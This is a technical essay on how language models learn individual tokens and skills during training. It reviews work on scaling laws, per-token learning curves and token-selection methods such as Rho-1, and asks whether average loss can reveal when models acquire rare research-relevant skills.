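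The Chinchilla data provide another check on the quantization model. Given a parameter exponent of 0.34, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or 0.25, and Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave 0.28. However, when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same formula to the reconstructed data, they got 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, where the model predicts 0.26. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quantization model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network starts on one skill as it finishes another. The Domino model predicts equal exponents, which seems closer to published results, though the paper does not present it as a full description of scaling.

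### What kind of skill research is

Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could estimate when a capability will appear from how often it would help a model predict text. For research, that frequency depends on what kind of skill research is.

If research skill is a single rare unit, the *a*/*n* result applies directly. A model would acquire the skill at one point in training without visibly changing the average loss, so a forecaster who watched only the average would get no warning.

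Research skill might instead be a combination of common units. In the decay example, a reader has to halve a quantity three times, compare two percentages and understand what "if" and "should" imply. Recipes, sports reports and legal arguments require all of these skills too, so models learn them early, and average loss falls as they do. Average loss would then reflect progress on the skills that research combines, even if their use in scientific papers barely affects it. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, as expected if most tokens depend on several units.

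The combination could still appear suddenly, because errors compound. A model that gets each step of a five-step inference right half the time completes it 3 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar pattern in models trained only on an algorithmic task, which gradually build up internal features and then suddenly master the task. In pretraining, a feature that is useless for science until the others are in place may already help with other text, and so lower the average loss.

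Research may also draw on a general ability, such as keeping track of what follows from a set of assumptions. Such an ability would also help a model predict computer code, detective stories and arguments on web forums. If the ability lowered the loss by 0.5 nats on one token in 100, the average would fall by 0.005 nats, or 2 to 3 per cent of Chinchilla's reducible loss. That is larger than much of the variation between random seeds, but a researcher who saw only the average could not tell what had caused the fall.

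Only the single rare unit has no visible effect on average loss. Real research probably involves all three, and getting from common ingredients to a new result may itself be a rare skill. The quantization model cannot settle whether it is, because it treats quanta as independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some quanta may depend on others, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

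### The convex-loss argument

nostalgebraist's point that a convex loss rewards a model most for improving its worst predictions gives a reason to doubt that any skill waits until the end. Given two areas of skill, a model should become passable at both before it excels at either. He imagined a tiny model that could make nothing of a certain type of text. As the model grew, a disproportionate share of its new capacity would go to that type until it was passable there as well. Progress would be gradual everywhere, from seeming to understand 10 per cent of the time to seeming to understand 11 per cent of the time. The only sudden improvement he knew of was GPT-3's arithmetic.

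But convexity can only partly offset extreme rarity. In the earlier example, the same gain in probability reduced loss 35 times as much on the badly predicted token as on the better-predicted one. If the badly predicted tokens are 1,000 times rarer, the improvement on the common ones still lowers the average almost 30 times as much. The convexity argument is therefore more convincing for whole genres, such as physics papers, than for a kind of inference that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. Even then, a model can become passable at predicting physics papers by learning their notation and stock phrases, without learning to follow their reasoning.

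In November 2021 nostalgebraist added a note to this part of the essay, which he had written without knowing about BIG-Bench, a project that tests models of different sizes on many varied tasks. Its organisers had shown preliminary results in which performance improved smoothly with size on two tasks and jumped at around 100 billion parameters on two others. Total performance across all tasks also began to rise faster at about that size, though he cautioned that this depended on which tasks the total included.

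The jumps count against his claim that sudden improvement is very hard to find. They don't refute the argument about loss, because they were jumps in task performance. The loss on each token of an answer could have been falling gradually while the model still got too many steps wrong to finish the task.

A skill can also improve continuously and still appear to be learned suddenly. *Position* (2025) describes a model by Nam and colleagues in which skills can be partly learned. In networks of this kind, a skill's strength is the product of weights in successive layers, and each weight grows faster when the others are larger. Growth therefore starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the error disappears. Rarer skills follow the same S-shaped curve later. Frequency can thus determine the order of learning even if the quantization model is wrong to treat skills as all-or-nothing.

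### Scaling laws from the statistics of text

The quantization model assumes that the frequencies of skills follow a power law, but more recent work suggests that scaling laws can arise without this. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. At each point, the walk was equally likely to take any link from that point. Nothing in this data follows a power law, yet the loss still fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data. The smooth fall in language models' average loss is therefore not evidence that skills have power-law frequencies, and the *a*/*n* result doesn't follow from the scaling law alone.

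Proofs show that the quantization mechanism can operate in several simple settings, including the artificial task with 500 subtasks. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, lists these proofs. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* is an attempt to unite the quantization mechanism with a rival explanation. It uses percolation theory, a branch of physics that studies how randomly connected points form clusters, to describe natural datasets. Some datasets consist of separate clusters, which correspond to quanta and whose sizes follow a power law. Others have one dominant, smooth structure that models approximate more and more finely. If language is mostly of the smooth kind, there may be no distinct final skills for a model to learn.

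Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent without mentioning skills. They measure two properties of a text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding context gets longer. The entropy that more context could still remove shrinks as *n*^−γ, where *n* is the number of preceding tokens. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. They find that it falls as *n*^−β for tokens *n* positions apart.

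A model can use a correlation only if it stands out from chance. In a training set of *D* tokens, chance correlations have a size of about 1/√*D*. Correlations between tokens *n* apart shrink as *n*^−β, so the distance over which the model can use them grows as *D*^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use the context within that distance well, its reducible loss falls as *D*^−γ/(2β). For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the measured values γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 give a predicted exponent of 0.141. For a set of simple children's stories, the predicted exponent was 0.185. Both predictions agreed with the losses of models trained on these texts, with no constants adjusted to fit.

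This theory suggests that models instead learn short-range dependencies first and long-range ones later, however common the words are. On the WikiText figures, ten times as much data makes the usable context 3.4 times as long. Going from 30 tokens to 3,000, about the distance between a paper's methods and its conclusions, would take nearly 6,000 times as much data. It would also remove about 70 per cent of the remaining reducible loss, so long-range learning as a whole would show up very clearly in the average. Much of that gain would presumably come from names, topics and style, and only a small part from arguments.

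Extrapolating that far is speculative. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory on usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, and in WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. The theory is also based on correlations between pairs of tokens. A reasoned conclusion may depend on several earlier tokens jointly without correlating with any one of them, as the answer in the artificial task does with its three bits. The theory does not predict when models learn such dependencies.

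## Tracking individual tokens through training

Researchers cannot tell from average loss alone when a model learns a rare skill. They can get closer by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and measuring each checkpoint's loss on the same held-out tokens, which gives every token its own loss curve.

### Early tracking studies

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tracked individual tokens through the training of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They sorted tokens by whether their loss was still falling, had started to rise or had levelled off. The tokens whose loss levelled off within the first tenth of training were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation marks. Tokens that had levelled off in a small model had also done so in larger ones, but some that levelled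 off in the largest model were still improving in the small ones.

The curves for models of different sizes largely overlapped when Xia and colleagues plotted them against average perplexity instead of training time. Two models with the same average loss had mostly learned the same tokens, which is good evidence for indirect tracking. But all the OPT models trained on the same text, so the result doesn't show that the relation would hold for different training data.

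Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tested whether the timing is repeatable. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different starting parameters and data orders, and followed a million tokens through 222 checkpoints of each run. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93 per cent of other tokens' curves were. When a model learns a token therefore depends much more on the token and its context than on the starting parameters or data order.

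They also recorded each token's "age of acquisition", the point at which its loss had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest value. A token's frequency in the training text explained 76 per cent of the variation in this age. Adding five other features, including how predictable the token was from the four before it, raised the figure only to 78 per cent.

This measure would probably give too early a date for when a model learns the research-relevant "not" in the decay example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits. If a model eventually gives "not" a probability of 0.95, the halfway point is 7.8 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 230. A model can get close to that by learning how common "not" is in English, long before it can compare two percentages. Chang and colleagues warn that a model can reach the same loss by relying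 on frequency or by more careful reasoning. The models also never really learned some of the tokens with the earliest ages of acquisition. The loss on those tokens reached its minimum early and hardly improved on random guessing.

### Fitting a curve to each token

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the loss curves of individual tokens to explain the shape of the average curve. They considered three reasons why average loss might fall along a smooth power law: the training process could impose that shape, each token's loss could follow its own power law, or different tokens could improve at different times.

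When they repeated a training run with different random seeds, a given token's loss dropped at about the same point each time, which counts against the first explanation. The individual curves didn't look like power laws either. A token's loss usually stayed high for a while, fell over a fairly short stretch of training and then levelled off. To date these drops, Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to each token's loss:

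token loss ≈ *F* + Δ / (1 + *e*^(λ(*a* − τ)))

Here *a* is the amount of training so far, *F* is the final loss, Δ is the size of the drop, and λ is how abrupt the drop is. The learning time, τ, is the midpoint of the drop. Suppose the loss on a token starts at 3.0 nats and ends at 2.2, with a learning time of 40,000 steps and a λ of 0.001 per step. At step 40,000 the loss is 2.6 nats, and 80 per cent of the drop happens within about 2,200 steps of that point.

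Wang and colleagues allowed Δ to be negative, because the loss on some tokens rises during training. They treat the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main drop in noisy data and don't claim learning follows it exactly.

### Rebuilding the average from the tokens

When a token's loss follows a sigmoid, the rate at which it falls is a pulse that peaks at the learning time and has area Δ. At any moment, the rate at which average loss falls is the mean of all the tokens' pulses.

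Wang and colleagues then simplified drastically. They lined up all the pulses at their centres, averaged them into a single shape, *g*, and gave every token this same pulse, shifted to its own learning time. If *p*(τ) describes how learning times are distributed across tokens, which they call the learning-time spectrum, then

rate of fall at *a* ≈ ∫ *p*(τ) *g*(*a* − τ) dτ

In other words, the speed at which the average falls depends on how many tokens are in the middle of their drop.

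The rebuilt rate closely matched the measured one. In robustness tests on 19-million-parameter models, which varied the training text and how it was split into tokens, the match had an *R*² of 0.955 to 0.988, where 1 would be perfect. Some agreement is inevitable, because averaging good fits to every token must give roughly the average loss. The match also held when every token had the same pulse. This result is more informative because it means the shape of the loss curve must come mainly from the timing of the drops.

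The spectrum had a long tail that roughly followed a power law. Loss dropped on many tokens early in training and on fewer as training went on, but the late pulses looked much like the early ones. The average loss can therefore stay nearly flat while the loss on a few tokens falls sharply. The median drop was 0.815 nats. If late drops are about that size, a drop on just one token in 80 lowers the average by 0.01 nats.

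The evidence comes from more than 110 training runs in three main sets:

- One 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, which Wang and colleagues followed step by step.
- Fifty runs of a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens, where learning time means the amount of data at which a token's loss drops.
- Sixty models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens, where learning time means the model size at which the loss drops.

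The method worked in all three. However, no run combined 6 billion parameters with 300 billion tokens, and the 1.5-billion-parameter run used less than 1/200 of the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022. If only much larger models can learn a token, these experiments could not measure its learning time.

### Which kinds of text come late

The training text was a mixture of Chinese and English, with web pages, books, papers, mathematics, reasoning and code. Wang and colleagues compared the average learning time and the typical drop for each kind:

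| Kind of text | Average learning time | Median drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and papers | Early | No separate figure |
| General web text | Early | 0.815 |
| Mathematics | Middle | 0.803 |
| English knowledge | Middle | 0.792 |
| Chinese knowledge | Middle | 0.829 |
| English questions and answers | Late | 0.796 |
| Explicit reasoning | Late | 0.806 |
| Code | Latest | 0.855 |

Models were also late to learn tokens that depended on distant context. Wang and colleagues measured this dependence as the shortest stretch of preceding text a model needed to reach 90 per cent of its predictive performance with the full context. Average learning time got later as this stretch got longer, up to the group that needed more than 256 tokens. This agrees with Cagnetta and colleagues' theory that models learn short-range dependencies first. But 256 tokens is less than a page, and a paper's conclusion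 may depend on a method described thousands of tokens earlier.

The median drop varied much less than the timing. For code it was 5 per cent above the overall figure, and for English knowledge it was 3 per cent below. The direct contribution of a kind of text to a fall in average loss must therefore depend mostly on how many tokens it has. If the loss on research-relevant tokens also dropped by about 0.8 nats, and they made up one token in 100,000, learning them all would lower the average by 0.000008 nats, less than half the 0.00002 nats in the earlier worked example.

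But the loss on research-relevant tokens may not fall by a typical amount. These tokens are so rare that the median for a whole domain would hardly change even if the loss on each of them fell by 5 nats.

### Why papers come early

Models learn papers before mathematics and code, even though papers are where research appears. This is because the measurement is an average over all the tokens in a paper, and most of a paper is ordinary prose that introduces a topic, describes equipment, refers to earlier work and repeats the names of things. A model that has learned English from web pages can already predict much of this.

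Suppose that 28 of a paper's 5,600 tokens are research-relevant, as in the earlier example. If a model learned the other tokens at step 10,000 on average and the research-relevant ones at step 100,000, the average for the paper would be step 10,450. The research-relevant tokens would take ten times as many steps to learn as the rest, but they would raise the paper's average by less than 5 per cent.

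Text that spells out its reasoning probably better shows when models learn the inferences in papers. A much larger share of the tokens in a worked solution follow from earlier steps, so learning those tokens late affects the average more. Explicit reasoning comes late in the learning order, which suggests that models learn scientific inferences late too. This evidence is only suggestive, because code came even later, and code is full of arbitrary names and formatting rules as well as logic. The order may also partly reflect how much of each kind of text the training mixture contained.

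A token's domain only roughly indicates what predicting it requires. None of these tracking studies labelled the tokens that express a new conclusion or a decisive step, so they cannot show where those tokens fall in the spectrum.

Labels alone might not be enough, because each sigmoid describes only one drop. In the decay example, learning how such sentences usually continue could cut the loss on "not" from 10.8 nats to 0.69. Learning to compare the percentages would then remove another 0.64 nats. A single sigmoid fitted to the whole curve would show when the first drop happened but largely miss the second, the one that matters for research. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a method that could help by splitting the change in each example's loss according to the direction in which the model's parameters moved. Several improvements on the same example can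 then show up separately.

### Rarity and difficulty

In the quantization model, how often a skill helps with prediction determines when a model learns it. Wang and colleagues tested the role of difficulty by training a small model on artificial arithmetic problems that used addition, subtraction and multiplication, with results that wrapped around at 23 as hours do at 12. The problems had ten levels of length, all equally common in the training data.

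The model learned the shortest problems first and the longest last, so difficulty alone can determine the order in which a model learns. The average loss fell almost in a straight line rather than following a power law, which supports the idea that the mixture of easy and hard material gives the curve its shape.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can predict a token well only once it has learned every regularity the token depends on. If so, the regularity that takes longest to learn determines when the model can predict the token well. A step in a derivation might depend on ten common regularities and one very rare one, and the model would learn to predict it late because of the rare one.

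*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this idea at the level of whole tasks. It followed 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and counted a task as learned when a model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold. The models learned copying first, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning last. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Some of the tasks combined two simpler ones, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the model learned the combined task no earlier than its parts.

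The agreement between models was much weaker when Liu and colleagues measured progress relative to each model's own best score. Their tasks were also far simpler than research.

Wang and colleagues found that the order in which the arithmetic model learned problems changed fairly little when they changed the training data. They trained the model again with many more short problems than long ones, and the two learning orders had a correlation of 0.87. The order varied more among the problems the model learned late, whose timing a forecaster would most want to predict.

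They also tested whether a model benefits from examples it is not yet ready to learn. They paused the arithmetic training at three points, replaced the answers to some unlearned problems with random wrong ones, and continued for 10,000 steps. The loss on held-out problems was almost the same as with the correct answers. So although a model can learn from tokens too rare to affect the average, a correct derivation may teach it nothing useful until it has learned enough to follow it. However, 10,000 steps is only a fortieth of the full run.

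Examples close to their learning time were much more useful. When Wang and colleagues moved 10 per cent of the training mixture from problems the model had learned early to problems it was about to learn, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. On real text, a similar change made validation loss fall 11 per cent faster. In the arithmetic experiment, loss on individual problems dropped earlier but not more sharply. A developer can therefore make a model learn some things earlier by changing the training data, as the quantization model implies.

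### Which tokens dominate the average

Common words account for most of average loss. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most frequent words made up about three quarters of a web corpus and nearly three quarters of a small model's total loss on it. In two larger Pythia models, with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the same words accounted for almost 70 per cent of the total loss. Average loss fell from 2.51 nats in the first of these models to 2.26 in the second, so about 70 per cent of that improvement must have come from common words.

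Chung and Kim's figures show how much unrelated text contributes to the average loss alongside a scientific conclusion. They do not establish that such conclusions have no effect on the average, because research-relevant tokens can be common words, such as the "not" in the decay example.

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, divided tokens in another way. They called the 122 most frequent tokens, which make up 40 per cent of the text, function tokens. These are mostly punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "of". They called all the others content tokens. They then trained two models and compared the losses according to the type of the token and the type of the one before it:

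| Preceding token | Token to predict | Loss, 1.5 billion parameters | Loss, 8 billion parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Content | 4.88 | 4.27 | 0.61 |
| Content | Content | 3.69 | 3.08 | 0.61 |
| Function | Function | 2.12 | 1.87 | 0.25 |
| Content | Function | 1.90 | 1.64 | 0.26 |

Both models learned to predict function tokens first. Content tokens that followed function tokens had the highest loss throughout, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these tokens dominate training. The larger model's advantage was also greater on content tokens, which make up 60 per cent of the text and account for nearly four fifths of the difference in average loss between the two models. But the smaller model had only two layers, so the comparison may not be typical of how models improve with size.

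This is consistent with Chung and Kim's result, because the 2,500 most frequent words include many everyday content words, such as "school" and "water". The two studies suggest that much of the average loss comes from predicting which common content word begins the next phrase. Sometimes that prediction requires reasoning, as with the figure 12.5 in the decay example, which comes right after a comma. More often, the writer could have continued in many ways, so much of the loss is irreducible.

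Simple statistics also explain a large part of what models predict. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They tried to reproduce the probabilities that the models gave to words from three measures: the word's frequency, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of its context. Early in training, these measures explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation. The share fell later, but it never went below half after the first few steps.

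The share fell furthest in the largest models, around the time they began to outperform small models on standard tests. The unexplained part could therefore include reasoning, but it also includes everything else the three measures miss, such as facts, long-range context and longer fixed phrases.

### Gains and losses within the average

A small change in average loss can be the net result of large changes on a few tokens. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models that differed in the size of their starting parameter values. Over 4 billion validation tokens, the model that started with smaller values had a lower average loss, but its predictions for most tokens were about the same or slightly worse. Nearly all of its advantage came from a minority of tokens.

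These were mostly tokens of moderate to high difficulty. The hardest tokens were typically fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. The paper attributes the gains to tokens that require a model to combine and reason about information from the context, which would make them the most interesting group for research. But it sorted the tokens by loss and did not check how many needed reasoning.

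Lowering the loss on some text can even raise it on other text. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, call this zero-sum learning, which happens when different examples pull the parameters in opposite directions. They found that the fall in loss slows abruptly early in training, and they attribute the slowdown to this effect. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it.

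In their main experiment, Chung and Kim enlarged a model's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens while keeping the training text the same. The average loss per word fell from 3.18 to 3.14 nats, but the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4. A developer who looked only at the average would have recorded an improvement and missed the higher loss on rare words, which probably include many technical terms. Enlarging the model instead of the vocabulary did not make rare words harder to predict.

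## Training on selected tokens

A token's loss curve shows when a model learns to predict it, but not whether learning it makes the model more capable. Researchers can test this by leaving some tokens out of the training loss and evaluating the resulting model. If every token contributed equally to a model's abilities, leaving out a third of them should make the model less capable.

### Rho-1

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They began with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that had already been through pretraining, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens into four classes by how far the line rose or fell:

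| Class | Change in loss over the run | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High to low | Fell by more than 0.2 nats | 26% |
| Low throughout | Changed by 0.2 nats or less, and ended no higher than average | 51% |
| High throughout | Changed by 0.2 nats or less, and ended above average | 11% |
| Low to high | Rose by more than 0.2 nats | 12% |

Only a quarter of the tokens became clearly easier to predict, and nearly an eighth became harder. Lin and colleagues also looked at tokens whose loss kept fluctuating, and most of these came from messy text such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references.

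They then designed a way to train only on useful tokens. It needs a second model, the reference model, which they made by training the same base model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text. Some of this text came from GPT models and some from hand-picked collections. For every token in the web pages, they calculated

excess loss = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model

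In each batch of about a million tokens, only those with the highest excess loss counted towards the training loss. Lin and colleagues selected 60 per cent of tokens for TinyLlama and 70 per cent for Mistral-7B, a larger model. The other tokens remained in the context, but the model was not trained to predict them.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a web page contains the text "Six hours is three half-lives, therefore 12.5 per cent should remain. We measured 19 per cent, so the decay is not first-order. Posts: 4566". The losses below are invented, and the table treats each entry as one token.

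| Token | Loss, model in training | Loss, reference model | Excess loss | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half-lives | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | Yes |
| therefore | 2.20 | 1.50 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 12.5 | 3.40 | 1.30 | 2.10 | Yes |
| not | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 (the last digit) | 2.30 | 2.35 | −0.05 | No |

Keeping 60 per cent of the five tokens leaves three. Ordinary training minimises the mean loss on all five, which is 2.10 nats, while selective training minimises the mean loss on the three it keeps, which is 2.50 nats.

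The rule correctly drops the digit, which neither model can predict, and keeps "12.5", which a model can learn to calculate. But it also keeps "therefore", which has a high excess loss only because the reference model has learned the style of worked solutions from its training data. And it drops "not", the word on which the conclusion depends, because the reference model cannot compare the two percentages either. If the reference model could compare them and gave "not" a probability of 0.95, the word's excess loss would rise only to 0.64, still below that of "therefore". In a real batch the cut-off would fall elsewhere, but tokens would still be ranked by excess loss.

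Lin and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on the same web pages. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Tokens counted in the loss | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | All 15 billion | 6.4 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 9 billion selected | 29.8 | 14.0 | 38.1 |
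| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | All 15 billion | 42.9 | 22.2 | 55.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 10.5 billion selected | 66.9 | 31.0 | 66.2 |

The selectively trained models matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones five to ten times as fast. The larger one came close to DeepSeekMath-7B, which averaged 68.4 after training on 500 billion tokens. Selection also helped outside mathematics, raising TinyLlama's average score on 15 tests by 6.8 points when Lin and colleagues trained it on 80 billion tokens of mixed text, code and mathematics.

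### What the gains imply

A model can become much better at mathematics when 30 or 40 per cent of the tokens have no weight, so the equal weights in average loss are evidently not the best for developing mathematical ability.

The experiment also shows how a model's ability can change without a matching change in average loss. Loss on the selected tokens fell further than under ordinary training, but loss on the unselected ones rose significantly. If the loss on 60 per cent of tokens fell by 0.10 nats while the loss on the other 40 per cent rose by 0.15, the average would not change. Across five checkpoints, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH improved as loss fell on the selected tokens and rose on the unselected ones. Five checkpoints from one run are limited evidence, but a forecaster who looked only at average loss could have misjudged how much mathematics these models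 had learned. Models that train on the same text in the same way may still show a close relation between average loss and ability, as the OPT models did.

The gains do not show that the selected tokens carry scientific insight. If one token in 100,000 is research-relevant, and a filter that keeps 60 per cent of the text keeps every one of them, their share rises only to one in 60,000. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes in how the model learned from common tokens. Lin and colleagues inspected examples and found that most of the selected tokens were closely related to mathematics, but they did not label decisive steps.

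Much of the benefit also depended on the high-quality text used to train the reference model. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself and selected the tokens that were easiest for it to predict. The average over six tests rose by at most 3.3 points, from 21.5 to 24.8. With the high-quality reference data, the gain on the same tests was 22.6 points. That data included MetaMath, which consists of rewritten training problems from GSM8K and MATH. The reference model was therefore good at selecting tokens that help with problems like those in the tests.

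The advantage shrank after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both the selectively trained and the ordinary models on the same 69,000 worked examples, which taught them to solve problems using computer code. The selectively trained TinyLlama's lead on MATH fell from 11.6 points to 2.2, and Mistral's from 8.8 to 3.4. Part of the original gap may have come from familiarity with this kind of problem, which the ordinary models could quickly acquire.

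It is also unclear whether the method would help the largest models. Lin and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on fewer than 100 billion tokens, and suggest that very large models may learn to concentrate on useful data on their own. When a 1.1-billion-parameter reference model chose the tokens for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 28.4 to 29.8 per cent.

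### Selection without a reference model

A simpler rule is to drop the tokens that the model already predicts well. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) ranked the tokens in each batch by loss or entropy and trained on the top 90 per cent. The paper calls these tokens high-risk because the rule borrows from financial methods that focus on the worst outcomes.

GPT-2 models with 124 million to 774 million parameters, trained on selected tokens, reached the same validation loss as ordinary training with about 6 per cent less compute. With equal compute, the smallest model averaged 39.1 per cent on nine tests when tokens were selected by loss, against 38.4 per cent with ordinary training and 38.5 per cent with Rho-1. The 0.7-point gain over ordinary training is weak evidence of greater ability, because nearly half of it came from one test, COPA, on which the lead was 3 points and the standard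 error almost 5.

ESLM keeps unpredictable tokens, such as random digits, because their loss is high, whereas Rho-1 drops them because its reference model cannot predict them either. ESLM mainly drops tokens such as closing brackets, whose gradients are already tiny, so it mostly saves computation and probably changes little about what the model learns. Average loss and test scores both improved slightly with ESLM, so its experiment does not separate the two measures as Rho-1 did.

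Bal and colleagues' comparison also suggests that the large gains from Rho-1 do not occur in every setting. They trained models from scratch on general text and tested them on reading, common sense and factual knowledge. Rho-1 beat ordinary training by only 0.1 points.

### Selection in fine-tuning

Later researchers have applied token selection to fine-tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of prompts and model responses. In September 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, compared several methods on about 36,000 mathematical examples from MetaMath. One was ssToken, a newer method that takes into account which tokens the model attends to. Another was their own method, BRIDGE, which estimates whether training on a token would lower the loss on separate validation problems. These are the scores on MATH, in per cent, averaged over three random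 seeds:

| Tokens used in fine-tuning | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Qwen3.5, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.6 | 4.3 | 40.1 |
| All | 16.7 | 22.9 | 49.4 |
| Chosen by Rho-1 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 47.3 |
| Chosen by ssToken | 13.9 | 23.3 | 49.2 |
| Chosen by BRIDGE | 16.0 | 24.1 | 50.4 |
| Random | 11.3 | 18.0 | 45.8 |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, every selection method did worse than training on all tokens. Rho-1 was 2 points behind and ssToken nearly 3. On the Gemma model, both matched or slightly beat training on all tokens.

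The token budget matters here. Wu and colleagues allowed each method about 75 per cent of the combined prompt and response tokens. BRIDGE removed a quarter of each. Rho-1 and ssToken select only within responses, so they kept the whole prompt and made the entire cut in the response. The share of response tokens they trained on was therefore

0.75 − 0.25 × (prompt length / response length)

Judging by the token counts that Wu and colleagues report for the Llama model, prompts were about 45 per cent as long as responses, which puts this share at about 64 per cent. That is well below BRIDGE's 75 per cent, so the comparison between these methods is not quite even. But it is within the range that Lin and colleagues chose for Rho-1, so an unusually small budget does not explain why Rho-1 did worse than full training. The random method is also an imperfect control, because it removed a quarter of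 each prompt too.

A more likely explanation is that the MetaMath examples were already clean. OpenWebMath contains forum signatures and timetables that a filter can usefully remove, but MetaMath consists of worked solutions, and leaving out a third of a solution may remove steps the model needs to learn.

Selection did preserve the model's other skills better. Full fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the Llama model's average on four general tests from 45.5 to 40.8 per cent, while Rho-1 lowered it only to 44.9. But when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on code, it scored 35.4 per cent on a programming test with Rho-1, the same as with random selection, compared with 44.7 per cent with full fine-tuning.

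They also found that a token's usefulness depends on which other tokens remain. If a prompt states that *x* = 3, that fact matters for learning to predict a step about *x*², but not a step about *y*. As they removed more tokens from either the prompt or the response, the usefulness ranking of tokens in the other changed, until its correlation with the original ranking was only 0.34. So no single list of important tokens would suit every training set.

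### Reinforcement learning on uncertain tokens

Token selection has also had striking results in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. The model learns from its own text instead of predicting what people wrote.

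Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, chose tokens by entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is before it picks the next token. If the model gives the possible tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Wang and colleagues examined over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth exceeded 0.672. Words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often open a new stage of the argument, tended to have high entropy. Word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy. They call the high-entropy tokens forks, because the model could continue its reasoning in different directions from there.

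They then trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems, using either every token or only the fifth with the highest entropy:

| Model | Average score on six tests, all tokens | Average score, top fifth | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| 14 billion parameters | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
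| 32 billion parameters | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training on a fifth of the tokens made little difference to the smallest model and helped the two larger ones. The biggest gain was on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, where the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.6 to 56.7 per cent, or about three more correct answers. When Wang and colleagues trained the smallest model on only the other four fifths, it did much worse than with all tokens.

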